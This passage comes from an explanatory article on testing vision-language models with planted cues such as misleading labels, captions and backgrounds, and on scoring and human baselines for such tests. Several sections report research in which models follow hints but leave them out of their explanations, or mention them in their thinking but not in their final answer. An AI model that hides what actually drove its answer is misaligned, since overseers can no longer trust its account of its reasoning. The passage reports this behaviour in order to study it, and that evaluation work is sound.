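| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 28 → 84 | 28 → 72 or 74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 18 | 0 → 4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 29 → 66 | 29 → 34 |
| Gemma3-4B | 26 | 31 → 92 | 27 → 88 |

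The added sentence increased cue following in every row. Unmentioned cue following fell for three of the four models on polygons but rose for all four on photographs, so the striking result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is not a general rule. Each row includes only scenes that the model had solved without cues, so the models were not tested on the same scenes and the table is not a ranking.

Qwen3.5-9B gives the clearest evidence that mentioning a cue in an explanation doesn't reliably show that a model followed it. With both cues present on polygons, all 48 of its explanations mentioned a cue, but it followed the cue in only half of them. Across models, mentioning a cue went with following it more often than with resisting it. However, the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory, and the direction often changed when they left out a single model.

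They also ran small samples on three commercial models. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on none of 48 photographs but followed them on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style or visual similarity, and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on 2 of 49 photographs and 19 of 21 style and similarity questions. Perhaps the models follow the cues more often when the picture is ambiguous, since a colour is easier to check than a style. All three are among their makers' smaller models, and larger ones may behave differently.

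### Text over videos and in captions

Written cues can also describe the scene instead of naming an option. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, put text over every frame of a video. In one example, the video shows a person securing wooden beams while the text describes someone cutting metal. Their benchmark also has versions with text that matches the video and versions with no text.

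Contradictory text lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 74.1% to 58.8% on clips from VideoMME, a general test of video understanding. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the paper reports a drop from 42.7% to 7.1% in one place but an accuracy of 28.4% with contradictory text in another, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

*PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tested whether added words can make a model call a caption sarcastic. It paired each of 1,000 images with three captions: a sarcastic one from social media, a literal description written by a model, and a mismatched one from a similar-looking image. The tested model had to say whether each caption was sarcastic with respect to the image, and the correct answer was yes only for the sarcastic caption.

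They then added cues to non-sarcastic captions. Some cues were words such as "lol", and others were hashtags, capitals or extra punctuation. A third kind was a sentence imitating the output of text-recognition software, such as "Visible text in the image says: 'Yeah, right.'" The image contained no such text, and they left it unchanged. They also removed existing cues from sarcastic captions.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last three columns, the paper counts a result as correct only if the model is right both before and after the addition.

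| | Sarcastic caption | Ill-fitting caption | With "lol" etc. | With hashtags etc. | With claimed image text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5 | 85.9 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9 | 99.3 | 78.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 94.7 | 89.8 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.3 |

LLaVA's accuracy fell from 85.9% to as low as 9.4%. InternVL and Idefics answer no to nearly everything, including about nine in ten sarcastic captions, which is the only reason they look stable. To notice this, a tester needs some items whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no.

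Mukhametsharip and colleagues identify Qwen2.5-VL as the exception. Adding cues lowered its accuracy, but removing them from sarcastic captions changed little. The model answers no to most sarcastic captions, so its accuracy on them had little room to fall. However, its underlying preference for yes over no was higher for a sarcastic caption than for an ill-fitting one in about 90% of comparisons. It could apparently distinguish the two, but its threshold for answering yes was too high.

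With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen's reported accuracy on ill-fitting captions rose from 61.5% to between 73% and 81% after the additions. A score that requires both answers to be right can't exceed the original accuracy on the same captions, so the score probably wasn't calculated as described.

A more basic problem is that the caption is part of what the model judges, so adding "Yeah, right" may change the correct answer. Many people would call the altered caption sarcastic. The researchers had people check 400 of the pairs but report no human check of the altered captions. Until someone does one, LLaVA's fall shows that it is sensitive to the added words, but not that its new answers are wrong. The polygon test avoids this problem because adding a sentence doesn't change the polygon's colour.

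### Planted hints in earlier research

The method comes from research on language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option always came first. The cues changed the models' answers but were often missing from their explanations.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended this to images. It used 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. Text cues included a hint and asterisks around one option, and image cues included a written hint and a thicker box. Each cue had one version that pointed to the correct answer and one that pointed to the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 sorted the explanations by whether they relied on the cue,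 mentioned but dismissed it, or didn't mention it.

Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned the cues much more often than other models did. But they mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box.

The researchers also tested backgrounds, using pictures of water birds and land birds in matching and mismatched habitats. Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 96% correctly in matching habitats and 64% in mismatched ones. Across the 12 models, between 41% and 94% of the explanations examined cited the habitat. But when the same models judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities, almost no explanations cited the person's gender, even where gender affected accuracy. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to use. If so, explanations are least informative about unreasonable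 cues, which are the ones testers most want to find.

A tester who reads only a model's final answer can also miss a hint that the model mentioned in its thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a language model that writes out its thinking before it answers. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its final answer.

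### When a label is good evidence

Following a written cue is often the right thing to do. Takeshita, Shioyama and Uchida (2020), in *Label or Message*, point out that we can't tell what is in a bottle that has no text on it. If a closed jar is labelled "sugar", "sugar" is the best answer to a question about its contents, even if a tester has secretly filled the jar with salt. A model that gives this answer has not made a perceptual mistake.

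The case is different when the contents are visible. *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images* (2023) reports a test with a photograph of steak topped with butter. The model described the dish well when the photograph had its true label. When the researchers changed the label to "Chicken Noodle Soup", the model included the soup in its description, although the steak was clearly visible. A test of over-reliance on labels should therefore use targets that people can identify without the label.

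The instructions should also say what the label or hint is for, because a model may otherwise guess. One model in the study by Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote that it was "instructed to follow the hint", although the hint was only someone's opinion. If the question is about perception, the tester can write: "Answer from what is visible. Words and marks added to the picture or question may be wrong, so ignore them." If labels are fair evidence, the instruction can be: "Use everything in the picture, including any writing."

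A mild warning may not be enough, as the note about the fallible annotator showed, but an explicit instruction to ignore text can work better. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that such an instruction made an image-recognition system more robust to misleading words pasted onto pictures.

The most informative design runs the same items under two instructions, one to use everything and one to ignore writing. If a model follows a false label under the first instruction but names the visible object under the second, it can recognise the object and was giving the label too much weight. If it follows the label under both, the tester should check whether it can recognise the object in the version without the label.

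## Scoring the results

The test gives one answer for each version of each item. Most scores come from three accuracies: A₊ with an aligned cue, A₀ in the neutral version and A₋ with a misleading cue. The last score also uses n, the number of items with a misleading cue, and k, the number of those items where the model chose the wrong option suggested by the cue.

| Score | In words | In symbols |
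|---|---|---|
| Help | aligned accuracy minus neutral accuracy | A₊ − A₀ |
| Harm | neutral accuracy minus misleading accuracy | A₀ − A₋ |
| Swing | help plus harm | A₊ − A₋ |
| Cue-following rate | share of misleading items answered with the suggested wrong option | k ÷ n |

If the cue is only mismatched, harm uses the mismatched accuracy and there is no cue-following rate.

In an invented example with 100 items and four options each, a model gets 50 right in the neutral version, 75 with an aligned cue and 35 with a misleading one. The help is 25 points, the harm is 15 and the swing is 40.

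The neutral accuracy cancels out of the swing, so very different models can have the same swing. Here is the earlier example as model A, beside two other invented models.

| | Neutral | Aligned | Misleading | Help | Harm | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 75 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Model B | 35 | 75 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Model C | 75 | 75 | 35 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Model B is poor at recognising the target and does well only when the surroundings reveal the answer. Model C recognises the target in three quarters of the items, gains nothing from a fitting background, and loses more than half of its correct answers to a misleading one. The swing alone does not distinguish the two models, even though B needs better recognition and C needs to give the background less weight.

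The swing is still worth reporting because both of its terms come from altered pictures, so any damage from the altering mostly cancels out. The background gap in ImageNet-9 and Mohammad and Younis's text measure rely on the same cancellation.

### Counting cue following

Model A gives 65 wrong answers when the cue is misleading. Each item has three wrong options, so about 22 of the 65 would match the cue by chance. If 45 match it, the cue-following rate is 45%, about twice the rate expected by chance.

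Luck is a rough baseline, since some wrong options are attractive without any cue. A better one is how often the model chose the same option in the neutral version. Suppose it did so 20 times:

| | Correct option | Suggested wrong option | Other wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Misleading cue | 35 | 45 | 20 |

The cue added 25 answers to the option it suggests, but accuracy fell by only 15 points because the other 10 answers moved from options that were already wrong. As with Gemini's descriptions of the mimes, the cue partly replaced one error with another, which accuracy doesn't measure. Papers also need to state the denominator, because those that use HAT's background error use different ones.

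To calculate the rate, the tester must record which option the cue suggests before seeing any answers. Otherwise the tester can easily see a common error and decide afterwards that the cue suggested it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) records these options in its S-MME benchmark, which has 320 questions about videos that average 15 minutes. For each question, a restricted view, such as the question alone or one short striking clip, makes a particular wrong answer plausible. The benchmark records that answer, and people checked that the shortcut was plausible and that the full video supports only one correct answer.

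### Comparing answers item by item

The rise from 50% to 75% doesn't show how individual answers changed. For example, adding the aligned cue might make 30 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong.

| | Right with aligned cue | Wrong with aligned cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right in neutral version | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong in neutral version | 30 | 20 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses only the 35 items that changed. If the cue had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, so about half of the 35 would go each way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

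(30 − 5)² ÷ (30 + 5) = 625 ÷ 35 ≈ 17.9.

If there were no real effect, this number would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and 17.9 roughly one time in 40,000. These figures come from an approximation that becomes unreliable when fewer than about 25 items change. In that case, the tester should calculate the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses.

The same two percentages could have come from 25 answers turning right and none turning wrong, which gives a statistic of 25, or from 50 turning right and 25 turning wrong, which gives 8.3. In the second case the cue, or the editing, changed the outcome on three quarters of the items, even though the net gain is still 25 points. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. In the original example, the 95% confidence interval for help runs from about 14.5 to 35.5 points, but it would run from 12 to 38 if the tester treated the two versions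 as separate samples of 100 items.

The five answers that turned wrong are worth examining, because an aligned cue should not push a model away from the right answer. The new background may be cluttered, or the editing may have damaged the target. The model's answers may also vary between runs, which a tester can check by running the neutral version twice.

Reordering the options can produce many such flips. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested benchmark questions with their options in eight different orders. On the median benchmark, the accuracy of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B varied by 5 points, but the answer it selected changed on 37% of the items. Testers should therefore use the same order in every version of an item or, better, run every version in the same few orders and average the results.

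McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. In 63 of the 115 video benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, near-duplicate questions made up at least half the items. By their measure of variety, a sample of 200 items was typically equivalent to about 32 distinct ones. In a cue-injection test, ten pictures of the same dog on different beaches are closer to one item than to ten. A bootstrap can account for this. The tester draws targets at random with replacement, keeps all the versions of each target together, recalculates the scores, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

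The number of items a test needs depends on how much the models differ. Mohammad and Younis measured each model on 100 source images, which gave a standard error of about 3 points for both text reliance and scenery reliance. Models differed widely in their reliance on text (a standard deviation of 21 points), so 100 images separated them well. For scenery the standard deviation was only 7 points, so many models ranked next to each other could easily change places.

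### Floors and ceilings

As in the MIME results, help and harm depend partly on how far a model's neutral score is from the ceiling and from the guessing rate. Model A's neutral score is 50%, which is 50 points below the ceiling of 100% and 25 points above the guessing rate of 25%. An aligned cue raised its score by 25 points, half the distance to the ceiling. A misleading cue lowered it by 15 points, 60% of the distance to the guessing rate. The help is larger in points, but the harm is larger as a share of the distance.

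A misleading cue can push accuracy below the guessing rate, which shows that the model is using the cue to pick wrong answers. With the marked polygons, for example, one model got only 4 of 100 right. The cue-following rate measures this use of the cue directly, and it can still rise when accuracy is already close to zero.

Dividing by the available room makes the result unstable when that room is small. If a model scores 29% in the neutral version, it has only 4 points of room to fall, so in a test of 100 items, four answers can move the result from "no harm" to "total harm". Statisticians often use log-odds instead, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale, model A's help is 1.10 and its harm is 0.62, so help is again larger. Neither scale is the correct one, which is a good reason to report the three accuracies so that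 readers can calculate the differences themselves.

Limited room for scores to fall also distorts tests that combine cues. Mohammad and Younis used pictures of water birds and land birds to compare the drop from several misleading cues at once with the sum of the drops from each cue alone. Across 25 combinations of model and test, the joint drop was more than 10 points smaller than the sum in 36% of cases and more than 10 points larger in 8%. They attribute the smaller joint drops to scores nearing their lowest possible level, since a second cue cannot lower the score for an answer that the first has already made wrong.

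If a model's probabilities are available, the tester can average the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. This can reveal shifts too small to change the answer. The choice of method may matter little for rankings, though. When Mohammad and Younis compared the two methods on 30 models, the rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.96).

### How far the question alone gets

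Random guessing gives the lowest baseline, but a model can score much higher using only the wording of the question. To measure this, the tester runs the model on the questions and options without any picture or video. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for three widely used video benchmarks, one general (VideoMME) and two that test expert or college-level knowledge (VideoMMMU and MMVU). These are the models' accuracies without video, in per cent.

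| | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

One question is about the direction in which a person is pouring cooking oil. The other options include the sink, the floor and the counter, so "into the wok" is the only sensible answer. Other questions can be answered from general knowledge alone, such as what a person climbing down a cliff relies on for support (a rope).

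These scores include lucky guesses. Assuming Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out an answer from the text, it worked out about 44% of VideoMME, 57% of VideoMMMU and 54% of MMVU. The model may also have got some of those answers right because it saw the benchmark in training. The reason hardly matters for scoring, because in every case the model got the item right without watching the video.

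Song and colleagues checked 115 benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as broken if a model with restricted input came within 5 points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy with the full video. Of the 115, 17 broke when a model saw only the answer options, 13 more when it also saw the question, and another 5 when it could draw on other questions in the same benchmark. In total, 35 broke without the model seeing any video. The share was 19% for benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. Some of the 35 may be very hard rather than badly written, because a benchmark also counts as broken if Gemini does little better than chance with the video.

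They propose reporting how far a model scores above the best shortcut. In their notation, s is the model's accuracy, c is chance, and ε is the best shortcut's margin over chance, so the score is

s − c − ε = model's accuracy − accuracy of the strongest shortcut tested.

The simplest score subtracts a model's accuracy without the video from its accuracy with it. A positive result rules out only the shortcuts that someone tested. On Video-Index, 840 hard questions that Song and colleagues selected from existing benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3% with the video and 18.7% without it, a gain of 60.6 points. People scored 55.0% with the video and 17.5% without it.

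Subtracting a model's score without the video from its score with the video can change which model ranks higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 22.5% with the video and 17.5% without it, a gain of 5 points. Molmo2-8B, an open-weight model, scored 19.0% with the video and 4.8% without it, a gain of about 14 points. The comparison is rough because Flash-Lite could use tools to inspect the video and seems to have answered only a small sample of the questions.

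Video-Index also shows that a floor can be lower than the guessing rate. Song and colleagues removed every question that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text, and that model then scored 1.4% without the video. A tester who filters items this way should measure the new floor with a model that wasn't used for the filtering.

A single question-only run may set the floor too low, because a model can learn patterns in the test that it didn't know beforehand. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divided the text of a benchmark into several parts, usually five. They trained a language model on all but one part, tested it on the remaining part, and repeated this until every question had been tested. Accuracy without video rose from 25.0% to 56.4% on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in video, and from 35.3% to 41.7% on VideoMME. VSI-Bench's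 questions are built from templates, which leave regularities. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is three or less.

The higher figure shows what a model could exploit, not necessarily what an untrained model does exploit. The risk of misreading a score is greatest when a model has been trained on similar questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made the same way as those in VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so the higher score with the video is weak evidence of better vision.

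A low question-only score also doesn't show that a model needs the whole video. *RSVideo* (2026), a benchmark of satellite and aerial videos, has five options per question. A model trained on such videos got 23.5% right from the text alone, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Adding one random frame raised this to 33.2%, shuffled frames to 35.1% and the full video to 36.6%. A single frame provided most of the gain, and the correct frame order added only 1.5 points. The equivalent check for a cue-injection test is the background-only version.

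The question and options are the same in every version of an item, so any advantage a model gets from the text alone cancels out of help, harm and swing. It can still account for part of the score in each version. If model A could get 40% from the text alone, its 50% in the neutral version would mean that seeing the target added only 10 points, and its 35% with a misleading cue would be lower than its score with no picture.

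### Why the mix of items changes the score

A typical benchmark contains mostly ordinary pictures, in which the surroundings fit the answer. If q is the share of items with an aligned cue and the rest have a misleading one, then

overall accuracy = q × A₊ + (1 − q) × A₋.

Model A would score 71% on a test with 90% aligned items (0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 35) and 55% on an even mix (0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 35). The 16-point difference comes entirely from the choice of pictures. Raising the aligned share by 10 percentage points adds a tenth of the swing to the score, here 4 points, so the swing also measures how much a benchmark's composition can change a model's score.

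An invented model D ignores context and scores 60% in every version. Model A scores 11 points higher than D on the first test and 5 points lower on the second. The two tie when 62.5% of the items are aligned. A leaderboard built from ordinary pictures would rank A first, even though D would be better for a user whose pictures are often unusual.

CueDial, which Mohammad and Younis released in October 2026, tests this on real models. Its questions are about whether a given object is in a picture, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. The share of misleading questions takes eleven values from 0 to 50%, with 30 sets of 200 questions at each. Four groups of test sets use misleading scenery and four use misleading writing. Each misleading question replaces a neutral one with the same correct answer, so a model that always answers yes gets the same score at every share.

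With this design, a model's expected error rises linearly with the share of misleading questions, and the slope is the extra error that the cue causes. Two straight lines cross at most once, so the ranking of any two models reverses at most once as that share grows, as it does for A and D.

To see how much the ranking of models changes, Mohammad and Younis chose, from 40 models, the one with the fewest errors on ordinary questions and measured how far it fell behind the best model at the worst share of misleading questions. It fell 17 points behind on one group of test sets and 26 on another when a pasted sentence denied that a visible object was there. The gap was 5 to 7 points with stickers naming an absent object and 2 to 10 with misleading scenery. The ranking therefore depends far more on contradictory text than on scenery, at least for these mostly small open-weight models. Some methods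 that choose a model by its confidence fell more than 40 points behind, because the misled models stayed confident.

Their other test sets show similar reversals. Across 18 models, how often a model made errors on random objects was nearly unrelated to how often it falsely reported objects that the scene suggests (rank correlation −0.15). InternVL3-14B made the fewest errors on ordinary questions, but the much smaller InternVL3-1B beat it on eight of ten sets of edited pictures, by 11 points on average.

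The mix formula can predict a score in a new setting only if the misleading items there are as hard as those in the test. Mohammad and Younis used a similar formula to predict errors on sets where 80% of the questions were misleading. For the photograph collection OpenImages, they predicted an average error of 32.1% and measured 28.7%. For COCO, they predicted 37.0% and measured only 7.8%, because about 70% of COCO's misleading questions were answered correctly by every one of the 21 models compared. The predictions ranked the models more accurately than they estimated the models' actual errors.

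Wrong labels can also make a cue look harmful. Mohammad and Younis had Claude Opus 5.5 check 837 questions on which nearly all the models had been marked wrong, without showing it the label or the models' answers. It judged 722 of the labels to be wrong, and a person who checked a small sample confirmed 24 of 27 such judgements. With the flagged questions removed, InternVL3-14B's error on the misleading OpenImages sets fell from 31.2% to 21.4%. When almost every model fails an item, the tester should check the label before attributing the failures to the cue.

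### Scoring matched pairs

Pair scoring gives credit only when a model answers both members of a matched pair correctly. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MVP (Minimal Video Pairs) benchmark, which has about 55,000 questions scored this way. Each pair has two similar-looking videos with the same question and opposite answers. A model that relies on the wording or the shared scenery will give the same answer to both, so it gets one right and receives no credit. Random guessing scores 25%, since each guess has an even chance of being right.

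People scored 92.9% on MVP, and the best open model in mid-2025 scored 40.2%. If a model's two answers were independent, 40.2% on pairs would correspond to about 63% on single questions. In November 2026, *V-JEPA-LM*, by Kim, Kim and Choi, reported higher scores for open models: 41.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 49.0% for PLM-8B and 58.1% for the best of their own models. They had trained their models on clips that they had reversed, mirrored or played at a different speed, so part of the models' lead may come from practice with altered pairs.

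A low pair score does not prove that a model failed to register the difference between the two versions. Kim and colleagues changed the speed of clips and asked a model trained in the usual way, on captions and questions, about the change. It gave the same answer to a clip and its altered copy 89% of the time, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Yet a simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's video features 87% of the time, so the model had the information but did not use it in its answer.

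*TimeBlind* (2026) applies pair scoring to 600 sets of videos with the same static content that differ only in how events unfold. The best of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, told the two videos apart in 48.2% of the sets, compared with 98.2% for people.

In a cue-injection test, the natural pair is the aligned and misleading versions of one item. Model A gets 75 aligned and 35 misleading versions right, so it passes between 10 and 35 pairs, and the tester needs the item-by-item answers to find the exact number. These pairs lack one of MVP's safeguards because the correct answer is the same in both versions, so a model that works it out from the question alone passes the pair without using the image or video. To prevent this, the tester can cross two targets with two backgrounds, for example by showing a mimed basketball shot and a mimed violin performance, each on a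 court and on a concert stage. If all four clips have the same question and options, a model that ignores the movement can't get them all right.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a cue-injection test:

- The number of distinct targets, and how many items the reviewers removed.
- Accuracy in every version, with help, harm and swing beside it.
- The guessing rate, and the model's accuracy with only the question and with only the background.
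- The cue-following rate, its denominator, and how often the model chose the same option without the cue.
- The number of answers that changed in each direction, with confidence intervals that keep all versions of a target together.
- The share of aligned and misleading items behind any overall score.
- The exact model, the wording of the question, the order of the options and, for video, the number of frames.
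- Human accuracy on the same versions.

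## Testing people on the same items

A change in a model's accuracy is easier to judge when people have taken the same test. People's answers to the neutral version show whether the target is recognisable without the cue. If people can't name a mime on a blank background, a model's failure to do so isn't unusual. Their answers to the aligned and mismatched versions show whether the cue also influences careful observers.

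The same items can rarely show both that a target is recognisable and how much a cue influences people. Showing that a target is recognisable requires items that people get right, but someone who has already recognised the action has little need for the background, so measuring the cue's influence requires items that people often get wrong.

### Actions with the hands hidden

Wurm and Schubotz (2016), in *What's she doing in the kitchen?*, deliberately made actions hard to recognise. They used three-second films of 30 actions, such as hammering and cracking an egg, that each belong in a kitchen, an office or a workshop. An actress performed every action in a room where it belonged, in a room where it didn't, and on a plain white surface. The researchers pixelated a circle around her hands and left the room sharp, so viewers could still follow her arms but not the objects. When 18 other people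 saw the first frame as a still picture, they could name an object in only 5.9% of the actions.

The main results come from 44 people. Each person saw every action once, with ten actions in each kind of setting. They pressed a button when they recognised the action, then named it aloud.

| Setting | Actions recognised | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| White (neutral) | 43% | 2,444 ms |
| Fitting room (aligned) | 54% | 2,477 ms |
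| Wrong room (mismatched) | 44% | 2,568 ms |

A room that fit the action raised people's accuracy by 11 points, and the wrong room didn't lower it. The paper reports a p-value of 0.002 for the improvement, but the test statistic beside it gives about 0.02. The difference is significant either way. A floor effect can't explain why the wrong room did no harm, though it may for the models in MIME. People who name actions freely are almost never right by luck, so their accuracy could have fallen by about 43 points. Perhaps those who could recognize the action from the arm movements trusted them, and the rest would have been wrong in any room.

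The response times cover only the 18% of trials in which the person answered correctly and pressed the button before the film ended. Wrong rooms slowed people by 124 milliseconds compared with the white setting. The 91-millisecond difference between wrong and fitting rooms was not significant.

Afterwards, only 10 of 43 people mentioned unprompted that some actions had taken place in odd rooms, and 28 did so when asked directly. The effects did not differ between people who had noticed and those who hadn't. A tester therefore can't use people's own reports, or a model's explanation, to find out whether the background mattered.

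Wurm and Schubotz had shown people these actions in 2012 without pixelating anything. The wrong room slowed recognition by a similar amount, but a matching room gave no advantage over the white one, because the actions were so easy to recognize that extra cues could hardly help.

Together, the two studies suggest that people rely on the room when the action is hard to see, but the studies do not establish why. People may give the room more weight when the movement is unclear, or they may always give it the same weight but make more errors that it can correct when the movement is unclear.

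Context still matters once the movement is clear. Bianco, Finisguerra and Urgesi (2024), in *Contextual Priors Shape Action Understanding*, had 72 people watch films of a child grasping an apple or a glass, either to eat or drink or to offer it to someone. At first, the colour of the plate or tablecloth was paired with one of the two intentions 80% of the time. In the test that followed, the colours no longer predicted the intention. People saw a third of a second from one of five stages of the movement and had to predict the intention. Even at the last stage, when the grip made the intention clear, they did better if the colour had earlier been paired with that intention.

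### Why easy items leave the second question open

The human scores in MIME come from items that people had already found easy, because Cho and colleagues kept only the mimes that most viewers had given the same label. People's near-perfect multiple-choice scores show that the mimes are recognisable, and that scenery doesn't distract people who recognise them. The scores don't show how people would respond if the mimes were as hard for them as they are for the models.

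This kind of selection is common and serves the good purpose of making sure that each item has a settled answer. For a naming experiment in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul and Wills (2026) used only photographs that all eight of their volunteers had given the same name. But testers who do this should describe the resulting human score as a check on the items, not as a measure of how people use context.

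Answer options can also make a target look more recognisable than it is. Van Nispen and colleagues (2017), in *Production and Comprehension of Pantomimes Used to Depict Objects*, asked 20 Dutch speakers to mime 60 objects, such as a whistle and an igloo, using only their hands. Half the speakers had one arm in a sling. Three students then judged each clip in each format.

| | Named without options | Chosen from four options |
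|---|---|---|
| Performer used both hands | 29% | 97% |
| Performer used one hand | 21% | 93% |

Both columns use the same clips. When viewers choose from four options, three of them drawn at random from the other objects, they only have to pick the one the gesture resembles most. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that these mimes are almost perfectly clear.

These people were miming objects, many of which have no typical action, so the mimes in MIME should be easier to name, and they are. People typed an acceptable answer for about 89% of MIME's clips on blank backgrounds. That is much better evidence that the movements are recognisable than their 99% accuracy on the multiple-choice version.

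### Misplaced objects

Researchers have compared people and models more often on objects than on actions. Many of these studies follow a method that Davenport and Potter published in 2004. As Davenport (2007) describes it, people saw a colour photograph with a prominent object for 80 milliseconds, then a mask (a second picture that cuts short their processing of the first), and then named what they had seen. The short exposure makes the task hard enough for the scene to affect people's answers.

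In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, on photographs from earlier studies of people. Its accuracy was 27 percentage points lower when the object didn't suit the scene. People's accuracy had dropped by 14 points in Davenport and Potter's study and by 13 in a 2013 study by Munneke and colleagues. Jacob and colleagues conclude that networks are more susceptible to context than people are.

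The direction of the difference may be right, but its size depends on arbitrary choices. Counting VGG-16 as correct whenever the right label is among its top five reduces its drop from 27 points to 20. The human drop depends on the exposure time, and the 80 milliseconds used was not chosen to make people as accurate as VGG-16. Jacob and colleagues also point out that the published human scores vary across people while the network's vary across scenes, which makes the difference hard to test statistically.

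Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, tested people and seven networks of 6 to 152 layers. Both people and networks did better with a fitting scene than with a mismatched one, but the gap was smaller in deeper networks. Deeper networks are also more accurate, so part of this difference may come from their having fewer errors for a fitting scene to correct.

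People saw each image for 32 milliseconds and chose from 27 options. They did best when the object was on plain white, while the networks did at least as well with a fitting scene. The comparison was uneven because the networks saw large objects in the centre and people saw small ones in any of nine places. In a pilot study with large, centred objects, people did no better with fitting scenes than with mismatched ones, so a tester who ran only the pilot could have reported that people ignore context. The pilot used computer-rendered objects on real photographs, which may have made the objects stand out.

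How long people see an image can affect whether they or a model seem to depend more on a clean background. Kul and Wills showed photographs of household objects in cluttered and unusual settings, either whole or cropped to the object. People typed the object's name, while CoCa, a model trained on images and text, chose from 1,000 labels.

| | Object alone | Whole photograph | Cost of the surroundings |
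|---|---|---|---|
| People, 50 ms | 83% | 71% | 12 points |
| People, no time limit | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| CoCa | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

CoCa looks robust compared with people who had 50 milliseconds, but easily distracted compared with people who could take their time. In both comparisons, the model and the people started from different levels of accuracy. The surroundings were also whatever happened to be in the room, so the drop in accuracy may come from clutter rather than a misleading scene.

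### A comparison at equal accuracy

In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) broke one expectation at a time in rendered household scenes by lifting an object 25 centimetres into the air, moving it to an unlikely room, or enlarging it. People saw a box marking the object's position, then saw the scene for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object. The researchers had collected the acceptable words from other people, who had unlimited time.

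Each of these changes lowered accuracy. Objects enlarged to two to four times their normal size were harder to recognise, even though larger objects are usually easier. People were much less accurate on small objects that were both floating and in the wrong place than on objects with no surroundings.

The paper also reports people's scores, in per cent, on real photographs with objects pasted into them, for four object sizes. The sizes are in degrees of visual angle; a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.

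| Object size | Neutral | Original photograph | Pasted, aligned | Pasted, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1° | 10.1 | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| 1.75–2.25° | 38.9 | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 |
| 3.5–4.5° | 62.0 | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 |
| 7–9° | 77.4 | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 |

The table helps with the problem that Wurm and Schubotz's two studies leave open. The original surroundings added 46 points for the smallest objects and only 11 for the largest, but they corrected a similar share of people's errors at every size, between 44% and 51%. On this evidence, context may help more when the target is unclear just because people make more errors for it to correct, and not because they give it more weight.

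Because accuracy varies so much with size, we can find people and networks with similar neutral scores and compare their swings. Bomatter and colleagues don't do this, but the comparison can be made from their figures. CATNet and CRTNet are networks that process the object and its surroundings separately, and Faster R-CNN is an object detector.

| | Object size | Neutral | Aligned | Mismatched | Help | Harm | Swing |
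|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.75–2.25° | 38.9 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 9.7 | 16.6 | 26.3 |
| CATNet | 3.5–4.5° | 38.9 | 71.2 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 14.4 | 46.7 |
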